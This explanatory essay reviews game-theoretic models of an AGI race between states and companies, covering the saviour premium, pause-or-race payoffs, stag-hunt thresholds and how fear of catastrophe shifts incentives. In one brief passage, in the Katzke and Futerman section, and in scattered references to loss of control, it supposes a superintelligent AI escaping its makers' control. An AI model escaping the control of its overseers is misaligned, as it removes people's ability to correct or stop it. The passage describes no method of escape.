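### Why the motive depends on a joint risk

Stafford and colleagues also consider a version in which a disaster harms mainly the state that causes it. Their example is the United States' rapid move from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. Those crashes didn't harm Germany or Japan.

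When the risk is private in this way, the leader no longer has a reason to deploy early to prevent the laggard's disaster. In the simplified game, a leader that didn't mind losing would wait, because it would face no danger if it waited and a 20 percent risk if it deployed its most capable version. A leader that feared defeat might still hurry, and Stafford and colleagues find that their other main results also hold when the risk is private.

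Because the risk is joint, it also matters whose fear grows. In the simplified game, defeat does 1 unit of harm to a state and a disaster does D units. If the laggard will deploy regardless, the leader gains about 0.46 + 0.11D by deploying its most capable version instead of waiting. That gain is about 0.7 when D is 2 and 1.6 when D is 10, so a leader that fears disaster more has a stronger reason to race.

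If the laggard expects the leader to wait, gambling on its own version gives it a 48 percent chance of winning and a 32 percent chance of disaster, while holding back means certain defeat. Gambling is the better choice only if a disaster is less than 2.5 times as bad as losing. If both states thought a disaster was ten times as bad as losing, the laggard would hold back and the leader could safely wait. But if only the leader thought so, the laggard would gamble and the leader would rush to beat it.

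Stafford and colleagues give both states the same level of enmity, so they do not study what happens when only one becomes more fearful. But they find that lower enmity never increases the lowest disaster risk the two states can achieve. Since lower enmity makes defeat matter less relative to disaster, this suggests that fear of disaster makes a race safer when both states share it. The danger arises when a fearful state faces one that is not fearful enough.

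### Do people who fall behind take more risks?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about the laggard's side of this argument. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The safe option moved a player forward one step. The unsafe option moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Nobody knew exactly when the race would end.

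The researchers had planned to test whether people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent rather than 60 percent, and whether a person's general attitude to risk predicted unsafe choices. They found no significant effect in either case. In a further analysis of 338 participants, people tended to choose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and also right after their opponent chose it.

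The opponent's last choice was a more reliable predictor than being behind. The effect of being behind was barely significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other, and it depended on what the participant had done in the previous round. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, so the finding is a reason to take the idea of a reckless laggard seriously but not strong confirmation of it. The setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment also could not test whether a leader would hurry to prevent a shared disaster.

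### What each argument has to assume

Tan's saviour premium exists only if a state believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, but the argument made by Stafford and colleagues does not require that belief. In their simplified game, the leader's best version and the laggard's only version carry the same 20 percent risk each time they are used. The leader deploys because it predicts that the laggard will keep trying, and because its own more advanced technology is likely to settle the race in a single attempt. A government could therefore decide to deploy even if it accepted that its laboratories were no more careful than its rival's.

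This makes the argument harder to dismiss as self-flattery. But the argument depends on predicting that the rival will deploy before it is ready, and a rival that is behind might prefer to wait and catch up. A state that mistakes a patient rival for a desperate one would create an unnecessary danger. In the simplified game, that mistake would raise the risk of disaster from zero to about 21 percent.

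Both arguments also depend on some difference between the competitors. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger to two competing firms depends on how far the leading firm's technology is ahead of a single safety standard that neither controls. Neither firm can reduce the danger by taking the other's place, and a high enough risk rules out an endless race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing states are also equally dangerous.

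Another shared assumption is that a safe victory ends the danger from the loser. In Tan's model the game stops when the first state deploys, and in the model by Stafford and colleagues a winner prevents its rival from causing a disaster in any later round. The assumption might hold if AGI gave its owner overwhelming power and the owner used it to stop everyone else. But if winning meant only a lead of a few months, the careless rival could still deploy its system afterwards, and the winner would have added its own risk without removing the rival's.

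The most serious limit of Tan's result is that the two chances of safety, and so the gap between them, are beliefs the state brings to the race. A mistaken belief lowers the threshold just as much as a correct one. Tan acknowledges this and leaves for later work a version in which states choose how much to spend on safety research, which could create a real difference in safety.

Tan also treats the gap as fixed when calculating the premium, even though elsewhere in the model more time for safety research raises the chance of safety. If the estimates in the example were correct and stayed the same, going first would cut the risk of catastrophe from 40 to 20 percent. But Tan calls the situation a "Savior's Trap" and argues that it increases the overall danger because everyone hurries. That may well be right, but the formula for the premium leaves out the effect of hurrying.

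Tan's formula linking research time to safety illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose the state has an 80 percent chance of safety if it takes all its planned research time, and the rival's chance stays at 60 percent. If the state cuts its research time by a quarter to finish first, its chance falls to about 70 percent, which halves the safety gap. If it cuts the time by 43 percent, its AGI is as dangerous as the rival's and the saviour premium is zero, and any deeper cut would make its AGI more dangerous than the rival's.

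## The view that greater fear restrains both states

If hurrying makes AGI dangerous, a state that fears a catastrophe has a reason to slow down, and so does its rival. In several models, enough fear on both sides makes a joint halt stable. But a state needs far more fear to stop while its rival keeps racing, and in some of the models no amount of fear would make it stop alone.

### Safety traded for speed

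Many later models of the race build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

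Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the losers, where e is enmity, measured on the scale that Stafford and colleagues later used. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

If two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up must be at least Δ less safe than the leader to overtake. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking gives the runner-up s − Δ and losing gives it (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3, that limit is 30 percent safety if e is 1, 60 percent if e is 0.5, and full safety if e is 0.3 or less.

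Enmity measures how bad defeat is compared with disaster, so greater fear of disaster has the same effect as less enmity. If a win is worth 1, a defeat 0 and a disaster −D, then enmity e equals 1/(1 + D). Raising D from 1 to 3 lowers e from 0.5 to 0.25, which cuts the risk in the example from 40 percent to zero. The leader can be more careful when the runner-up is more afraid, because the runner-up's calculation limits how safe the leader can be. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so fear always rises on both sides at once.

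They also find that the race can become more dangerous when teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The risk of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows either capability, and 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities. Halving the enmity lowers these risks to zero and 42 percent.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the same model to study a promise by competitors to give away part of their winnings. If the winner gives half to causes that all the competitors value as much as their own success, enmity falls by half and the leader can be up to twice as safe. The competitors gain most from such a promise when the race is most dangerous. This depends on the original model's assumption, which Bova and colleagues point out, that a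 disaster hurts every competitor equally.

### Pausing beside a rival that pauses or races

Roussel and colleagues replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing, where s is 1, and racing, where s is 0.85. They base the 15 percent risk from racing on surveys of AI researchers, including data from more than 2,700 people, 38 to 51 percent of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. The model attributes all of the danger to racing, but the surveys concern advanced AI in general and do not show how much of the danger comes from racing.

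The expected payoff for state i, with j as its rival, is:

P(i wins) × [s_i − (1 − s_i)D] + P(i loses) × [s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)D]

If the state wins, it gets a prize of 1 with probability s_i and otherwise suffers a catastrophe of severity D (C in the paper). If its rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the winner takes everything when W is 1.

The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability and on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Two equally capable states that make the same choice each win half the time. If only one races, its odds of winning rise to exp(0.15/σ) to one. With σ at 0.1, that is about 4.5 to one, or an 82 percent chance.

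With W at 1, one of two equally capable states expects the following:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | 0.182 − 0.123D |
| State races | 0.695 − 0.123D | 0.425 − 0.15D |

If the rival pauses, racing adds 0.195 to the state's chance of a safe win but raises the risk of catastrophe from zero to 12.3 percent, so pausing is better once D exceeds 0.195/0.123, or about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing lowers the state's chance of a safe win by 0.243 and reduces the total risk only from 15 to 12.3 percent, so pausing is better only if D is above about 8.9.

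Greater fear favours restraint whether the rival pauses or races, but each unit of severity adds about four and a half times as much to the case for restraint when the rival pauses. A state that thinks a catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning is good should therefore pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races.

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible results into four "worlds". Three of them can occur between equally capable states:

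| Severity (D) | Both pause | State races alone | Both race | State yields alone | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Preemption |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Safe Harmony |

In the Preemption world, both states race. At equal capability, each would race even if the other paused, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The Trust world is an assurance game. In Safe Harmony, both states pause, and at equal capability neither needs assurance that the other will pause.

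The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be more capable than the other. Suppose the stronger state would win nine times in ten if both made the same choice. Once D passes about 1, it pauses even if its rival races, because it would still win two times in three and pausing would cut the total risk from 15 to 5 percent. The weaker state races until D passes about 3.7, because racing while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. Between these two values of D, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races.

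In the Trust world, a more fearful state also needs less confidence that its rival will pause before it pauses itself. When two states are equally capable and D is 2, pausing is the better choice only if the rival is more than 79 percent likely to pause. That threshold falls to 20 percent when D is 5 and to 3 percent when D is 8.

These thresholds change a great deal with the settings:

| Setting, at equal capability | Pauses beside a pausing rival if D is above | Pauses beside a racing rival if D is above |
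|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Greater uncertainty makes pausing easier because racing no longer buys such a large advantage. A smaller prize for the winner also helps.

In the model, a state that takes more risk also races faster. Raising the risk of racing from 15 to 30 percent lowers the threshold from 1.6 to 0.6 when the rival pauses, but raises it from 8.9 to about 21 when the rival races. The second threshold rises because cutting twice as many corners makes the racer so much faster that a state that yields almost never wins. If the risk doubled without any gain in speed, the threshold when the rival races would instead fall to about 3.1. A government that learns that racing is more dangerous than it thought would therefore need to know whether the extra danger comes with extra speed.

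A more serious difficulty is that Roussel and colleagues describe pausing as a temporary halt to maximise safety, yet give a state that pauses against an equally capable racing rival an 18 percent chance of winning. That chance fits a state that continues carefully better than one that stops. If a state that stopped could never win, yielding would leave the total risk at 15 percent, and racing would be better by 0.425 however severe the catastrophe. The threshold of 8.9 exists only because the slower state might still win, with a perfectly safe system.

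Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more afraid, which would bring a joint pause closer. They point to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and to the government AI safety institutes that followed. These are signs of concern, but they do not show whether a government puts D at 1 or at 10, a difference that determines whether it races in the model.

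### When the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game

Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, derive a simpler condition. The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If one country accelerates and the other keeps to its normal pace, the slower one has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c from hurried AGI. Here c is a single number for the size of that harm, not a probability.

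| | Rival keeps to its normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to its normal pace | (A + B)/2 | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | (A + B)/2 − c |

Subtracting the top row from the bottom row gives the advantage of accelerating:

- If the rival keeps to its normal pace, the advantage is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.
- If the rival accelerates, the advantage is (0.5 − x)(A − B).

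The first expression is negative once c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B). The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a coordination game in which joint restraint is stable. The second expression doesn't contain c, because a rival that accelerates has already imposed the shared cost on both countries.

For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, accelerating gains a country 1.6 by improving its chance of being first. If its rival is cautious, accelerating is better than caution by 0.6 when c is 1 and worse by 2.4 when c is 4. If its rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 1.6 whether c is 4 or 4,000. This is Tan's cancellation effect, but here it applies only when the rival has already chosen to race.

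In this model, therefore, fear never makes one country yield while the other does not. Abraham and colleagues consider Chicken, the game in which it would, but think its conditions are unrealistic for AGI. As long as being first is worth more than being second, Chicken requires that the slower country be more likely to finish first and that hurried development do good instead of harm.

A country may be unsure whether its rival will hold back. If h is the probability that it will, restraint is better when hc is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B). In the example, h must be above 40 percent when c is 4 and above 4 percent when c is 40. As the feared cost c grows, the required probability falls towards zero but never reaches it.

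Abraham and colleagues also study a longer race, in which the countries choose again in each round and receive returns from ordinary AI progress until one of them builds AGI. When c is 1, a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma, but joint restraint can be stable in the longer race. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable if it gives a country at least 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50 percent chance, the difference must be at least 0.6, so restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

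When c is 4, the opposite happens. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, a country holds back only if it would gain no more than about 0.27 extra in the meantime by accelerating alone. At 50 percent, it holds back even if it would gain up to 2.4 extra, because the shared loss is closer. Restraint between two countries that are afraid enough can therefore grow stronger as AGI approaches, as long as each still expects the other to hold back.

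### How bad the catastrophe has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the essay that compares the race to a stag hunt, expresses the threshold for restraint as a probability of catastrophe, R. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1 and a catastrophe is worth −D. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. A state that builds while its rival holds back has an expected payoff of (1 − R) − RD. Restraint is better when this is below zero, which happens when R is above 1/(1 + D).

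If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a stag hunt once the risk passes 10 percent. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. The essay uses this to answer Hunter Ash, who thought deterrence could not work unless the probability of doom was well above 50 percent. In this model, 50 percent is the right threshold only for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be only as bad as winning would be good.

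One reader objected that winning might be worth that much, since the winner could use the resources of the universe as it wished. The reader added that a leader might see rapid AI progress as a personal escape from ageing and death. A leader with those hopes could understand a high risk of catastrophe and still accept it. The argument that the race is a stag hunt therefore depends on how much leaders value victory as well as how much they fear disaster.

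At the 10 percent threshold, a state would need to be certain that its rival would stop. If the risk were 20 percent and D were still 9, it would need to think the chance of its rival stopping was above 44 percent.

The worse it would be to lose, the more a state must trust its rival to stop before it will stop too. If losing were five times as bad as winning was good, the required chance of the rival stopping would rise from 44 to 71 percent. The threshold would not change, as the essay notes, because a state whose rival has stopped can't lose to it. A state that fears both defeat and catastrophe may therefore prefer a joint halt to anything else and still race, because it isn't sure enough that its rival will stop.

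### Trust between states that would rather not race

Katzke and Futerman begin with two assumptions that advocates of racing make: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive. They argue that these assumptions imply a race would be extremely dangerous. A rival facing permanent defeat might attack the leading project before it was finished. A system powerful enough to defeat any army would threaten its maker if it escaped control. Even under control, it could give a small group overwhelming power at home, which could end democracy in the United States.

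The last of these dangers falls mainly on the state that wins. Unlike a shared catastrophe, it therefore gives a state reason to hold back even if its rival keeps racing. That danger may or may not outweigh the fear of a foreign power with the same technology.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with example payoffs. A state gets 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it alone defects, 1 if both defect and 0 if it alone cooperates. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make cooperation the better choice whatever the rival does.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of cooperating. They conclude that methods for checking on a rival could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

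They also give an example in which a state builds despite the danger. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States does not build it, it believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which would bring either a loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If the United States thinks these two outcomes are equally bad, it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

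Greater fear of catastrophe could also reverse it. Suppose a Chinese project would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI. Holding back then carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and an 18 percent risk of defeat, while building carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Leaving aside any gain from winning, the United States should hold back if it considers catastrophe more than 2.25 times as bad as defeat. Fear restrains the United States here because it thinks China will probably not build.

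*Against racing to AGI* also questions whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If a state mainly worries that a rival might gain one, an agreement that stops both would also protect it. A smaller prize lowers the thresholds in the models of Roussel and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues, so doubts about the value of winning encourage restraint, as fear of catastrophe does.

For an agreement to hold, states must also have reason not to cheat. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) assign a value of 1 to keeping an agreement, 1.5 to winning after secretly breaking it, and 0 to defeat or catastrophe. With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile only if it gives the cheat more than a 74 percent chance of winning. They expect that fast detection could keep that chance closer to 50 percent. If winning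 is worth 2, however, a 56 percent chance is enough.

Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI, so treating the two as equally bad makes the agreement look more stable than it would be. A state that cheats and then loses the resulting race would be better off than their model assumes.

### Models in which competition is harder to escape

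Another RAND author, Root (2026), is less optimistic about repeated competition. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other instead. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play and preemptive strikes, each of which makes competition worse. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repeated choices can encourage cooperation when caution brings better results in the meantime. But Root also finds that growing risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation could make cooperation possible.

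*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how to verify AI restraint, keeps the prisoner's dilemma, so both governments advance unless there is monitoring. The most each government will pay for verification is limited by how much more it values a joint pause than a joint race. Greater fear of the race's consequences should widen that difference. Even fear too weak to end the dilemma could therefore persuade governments to pay for monitoring that would make a pause possible.

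Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people may race without having anything to gain from it. This answers a common objection to stag-hunt accounts of AI, which is that the states and companies involved are clearly racing. Grace imagines cities rushing to bring in wooden horses before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities do this is a poor reason for a city to bring in a horse of its own.

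Grace is right that behaviour doesn't reveal the true payoffs. But a catastrophe in an AGI race would not be confined to the state that caused it, and a state has to plan for what its rival will do even if the rival is mistaken. If a rival wrongly believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever the other state does, knowing about the mistake does not make restraint any safer.

### Equal care and equal fear

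These models mostly treat the two sides as equally careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team trades speed for safety at the same rate. Roussel and colleagues assign the same 15 percent risk to any racing state that wins, and Abraham and colleagues impose the same cost whichever country accelerates. None of the models includes Tan's saviour premium. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a careless enough rival would reverse the effect of severity.

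They also allow for a rival that might stop, and most of the restraining effect of fear comes from this possibility. If the rival is certain to race, severity no longer affects the choice in Abraham and colleagues' model or in the stag hunt essay. It still has some effect in Roussel and colleagues' model, but only because a state that pauses might win.

Most of the models also assume that both states are equally afraid. If one is more afraid, it may have no good way to act on its fear. In the RAND example, if one country puts the shared cost at 4 and the other puts it at 1, the less fearful country accelerates regardless. The more fearful one accelerates too if it knows this. Under Roussel and colleagues' first settings, a state with D at 5 would also race against an equally capable state with D at 1, but a state with D at 10 would yield.

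Roussel and colleagues list differing beliefs about how much harm a catastrophe would do as a subject for later work, and expect them to affect whether a pause is rational. Abraham and colleagues do the same for differing perceptions and for incomplete information, where a country does not know what its rival wants or believes. A government in that position could race against an equally frightened rival because neither knows that the other would prefer to stop.

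## When racing lowers the total risk and when it raises it

Tan's saviour premium leaves out the danger of hurrying, and most of the models that favour restraint leave out differences in how careful the competitors are. Both affect whether racing makes a catastrophe more likely, and therefore whether a more fearful state should race harder. The condition below accounts for both. It is derived here from parts of the published models and does not appear in any of them.

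### One condition for both views

Suppose a state is deciding whether to race against a rival that will build AGI in any case. It needs four estimates:

| Estimate | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning (q) | The probability that the state wins if it races | 50% or 30% |
| Own risk | The probability of catastrophe if the state races and wins | 10% |
| Hurried rival's risk | The probability of catastrophe if the rival wins against a state that is racing | 40% |
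| Unopposed rival's risk | The probability of catastrophe if the state yields and the rival can take its time | 30% |

If the state yields, the rival wins and the total risk is 30 percent. If the state races, the total risk is an average of its own risk and the hurried rival's, weighted by each side's chance of winning. Let the prize be worth 1 and a safe defeat 0. Racing is then better than yielding by:

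q × (1 − own risk) + D × (unopposed rival's risk − total risk if the state races)

The first term is the expected prize, which doesn't depend on D. The second term is positive if racing lowers the total risk and negative if racing raises it. Greater severity therefore favours racing only if:

q × own risk + (1 − q) × hurried rival's risk < unopposed rival's risk

If a state has an even chance of winning, racing lowers the total risk from 30 to 25 percent. If its chance of winning is only 30 percent, racing raises the risk to 31 percent. Racing leaves the risk unchanged when the chance of winning is one in three.

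With an even chance of winning, racing is better than yielding by 0.95 when D is 10 and by 2.95 when D is 50. With a 30 percent chance, racing is better by 0.17 when D is 10 but worse by 0.23 when D is 50, and the state should yield once D passes 27. Two governments could therefore agree about how careful each side is and still respond to greater fear in opposite ways if one has a better chance of winning.

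The reason is easier to see with the terms rearranged:

q × (unopposed rival's risk − own risk) > (1 − q) × (hurried rival's risk − unopposed rival's risk)

The left side is the risk that the state removes by winning in its rival's place, and the right side is the risk that it adds by making the rival hurry and then losing anyway. With a 30 percent chance of winning, the state removes 6 percentage points of risk and adds 7. A careful state that is far behind therefore has a poor case for racing on safety grounds, however reckless it thinks the leader is.

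The saviour premium is the special case in which a state that chooses to lead is certain to do so (q = 1). The hurried rival's risk then drops out, and the state only has to be safer than its rival for racing to lower the total risk. If all three risks are equal, the two sides of the condition are equal and severity cancels, as in Tan's basic model. If the two states are equally careful and hurrying adds any danger, racing raises the total risk, so fear favours restraint.

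The condition also assumes that the rival will certainly go ahead. If the rival might stop, the state should multiply the unopposed rival's risk by the chance that it continues. If the state has an even chance of winning, racing then lowers the total risk only when the rival is more than 83 percent likely to continue. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what. They think no rival is that certain to race, and that holding back makes a state's opponents substantially less likely to race.

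### If a state that yields can still win

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses still has some chance of winning with a perfectly safe system, which makes yielding safer than it is in the example above. They also assume that two racing states are equally dangerous. By changing only the second assumption, we can see how careless a rival must be before fear becomes a reason to race in their model.

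Under the main settings, a racing rival wins 82 percent of the time against an equally capable state that pauses. If both race, each wins half the time. The total risk is therefore 0.82 times the rival's risk if the state pauses, and the average of the two states' risks if it races. Racing lowers the total risk only if the state's own risk is below about 63.5 percent of its rival's. For a state with the published racing risk of 15 percent, the rival's risk would have to be about 24 percent or more for racing to lower the total.

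| Rival's risk (own risk 15%) | Total risk if both race | Total risk if the state yields | What greater severity does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15.0% | 12.3% | The state yields once D passes 8.9 |
| 20% | 17.5% | 16.4% | The state yields once D passes about 21 |
| 24% | 19.5% | 19.6% | Almost nothing |
| 30% | 22.5% | 24.5% | The case for racing gets stronger |

The first row is the original model. In the second row, a difference of five percentage points more than doubles the severity needed to make the state yield. So fear can lose much of its restraining effect even when a government doesn't think its rival is reckless, but it starts to favour racing only when the government sees a large difference.

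How much safer a state must be than its rival before fear favours racing depends on how much speed it gains by racing. If Roussel and colleagues' measure of uncertainty doubles, a state that pauses wins almost a third of the time, and its own racing risk must be below 36 percent of its rival's before fear favours racing. If a state that paused could never win, fear would favour racing even if the state were only slightly more careful than its rival.

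These figures keep the racing rival's speed at its published level. In the original formula, a more careless rival would also be faster, and so harder to beat whether the state raced or paused. Including this effect lowers the threshold for the rival's risk to about 22 percent.

If racing makes the rival hurry, however, it is less likely to lower the total risk. Roussel and colleagues assume that a racing rival poses the same risk whether or not anyone is racing against it. If the rival's risk instead fell from 24 to 20 percent once the state yielded, racing would lower the total risk only when the state's own risk was below about 9 percent, rather than 15 percent.

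### How much danger hurrying adds

In the first example, competition raised the rival's risk by 10 percentage points. If it raised that risk by 20 points instead, a state with an even chance of winning would no longer lower the total risk by racing. Nobody has measured the real increase, so the case for an increase rests on arguments and models.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before more capable ones replace them. Researchers will therefore know less about safety when each new level arrives. Competition also draws people and AI labour away from safety work. And testing whether a system is dangerous is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when it is.

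Tan's formula linking research time to safety can be used to estimate how much lost time could matter. In this example, a state would have a 10 percent risk and its rival a 30 percent risk if each completed its planned research. Under the formula, if a developer uses only a fraction f of its planned time, its risk becomes the original risk raised to the power f. The table assumes an even chance of winning and that racing shortens both sides' research time by the same proportion.

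| Research time lost by both | Own risk | Rival's risk | Total risk if both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| 10% | 13% | 34% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% | 41% | 29% |
| 30% | 20% | 43% | 32% |
| 50% | 32% | 55% | 43% |

If the state yields, the total risk is 30 percent. Racing therefore stops lowering the risk once both sides lose a little over a quarter of their research time. If both lose half, the state's own risk is higher than the risk its rival would have run unopposed. Racing would then raise the total risk even if the state were certain to win.

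The formula is severe because it makes a catastrophe certain if nobody does any safety research. If some of the danger doesn't depend on research time, hurrying does less harm than the table shows. But a state that is three times as careful as its rival at a normal pace can easily lose that advantage by racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out a reply from advocates of racing. Safety researchers may need highly capable systems to study, and may soon depend on AI for much of their work. If so, slowing AI would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that many of the dangers are political, and that laws and agreements between rival governments take time however good the technology is. This is a good answer for misuse and war, but it is less convincing for loss of control, where technical work matters more and extra time is useful only if researchers can learn something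 from it.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds this disagreement into a model of competing AI companies. Some of the danger comes from training a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows, and the rest accumulates each month that a dangerous system is in use. Slower development gives safety researchers more time to reduce both dangers, but it also means more months at each level of capability. If safety research taught nothing, slowing down would only prolong the danger. At the rate of learning Gan assumes, slower development is much safer.

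The main scenario has three equally careful companies that each put half of their computing power into making AI more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. At the pace that would be best for the three companies together, the transition would take 69 months and carry a 6 percent risk. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 75 percent comes from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the model's settings to match it.

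If one company adopts the slower pace alone, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. Based on the published figures, the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals had not reacted. The company's own restraint therefore accounts for about 14 of the 18 percentage points, and the rivals' cuts account for about four.

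Gan finds that when a company eases off slightly, its rivals do the same only if the prize for winning is large enough compared with what a company keeps whether or not it wins. With three companies, the prize must be more than three times that amount, and if it is smaller, the rivals speed up. With two companies, the threshold in Gan's formula is zero, so the single rival would always ease off a little. The two-company result somewhat supports the idea that one state's racing makes the other hurry, although Gan did not write the model for states.

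Competition can also make AI more dangerous by using up resources. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed when more firms are racing, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the size of the market. According to an account from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because each then has enough to work on both speed and safety.

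*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) found that additional players make everyone less reckless, and that the main danger comes from having at least two. Polborn also co-wrote the later model, so the difference comes more from the models' assumptions than from a dispute between economists. In both models, going from one competitor to two is associated with greater danger, and that is the step that matters for a race between two states.

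In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants tended to follow an opponent's unsafe choice with one of their own. This looks like a hurry effect, but they were playing for small stakes in an invented race.

However, a careful competitor does not have to hurry. The UChicago Harris account describes a possible government AI project that would put safety before speed, which could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more cautious. In terms of the general condition, such a project would have some chance of winning at a low risk and would lower the rival's risk instead of raising it. A state that fears a catastrophe could therefore have good reason to stay in the race without going as fast as possible.

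The state could also try to make its rival safer. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about controlling AI. They point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If shared research cut the rival's risk from 30 to 20 percent when it was unopposed and from 40 to 30 percent when it was hurried, the total risk in the first example would be 20 percent whether the state raced or yielded, so racing would no longer be safer.

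Some of that benefit might disappear, because safer technology can encourage people to go faster. In one of Gan's examples, safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, which would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent at the original pace. But the companies speed up, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. In their model, firms that keep pace with the rising safety standard can increase their profits without any risk. Faster progress makes this patient strategy more profitable, though even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

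### How fast a fearful state should go

A government can usually choose how fast to race. It can spend more, skip a round of tests or bring forward a release, and each step makes it more likely to win but less likely to win safely. If the rival's behaviour doesn't change, a little more effort lowers the total risk as long as:

increase in q × (rival's risk − own risk) > q × increase in own risk

Racing lowers the total risk when the benefit of replacing a more dangerous winner exceeds the danger that racing adds if the state itself wins, and raises it when the added danger is greater. If the rival speeds up in response, the added danger also includes the rival's extra risk multiplied by its chance of winning.

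The next table shows four possible speeds for a state whose rival has a fixed risk of 30 percent. The costs are in the same units as the prize.

| Speed | Chance of winning | Own risk | Total risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | 8% | 21.2% | 0 |
| Moderate | 50% | 10% | 20.0% | 0.1 |
| Fast | 60% | 12% | 19.2% | 0.2 |
| Flat out | 65% | 16% | 20.9% | 0.3 |

A state that doesn't mind a catastrophe (D = 0) goes slowly because the extra chance of winning isn't worth the money. A state chooses the moderate speed once D passes 1.5 and the fast speed once D passes 2.75. It never chooses the top speed, however afraid it is, because that would raise the total risk.

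If speed costs nothing, the same fear has the opposite effect. A state with D at 0 goes flat out, since that gives it the best chance of a safe victory. Once D passes about 1.1, the state slows to the fast speed and stays there as D rises further.

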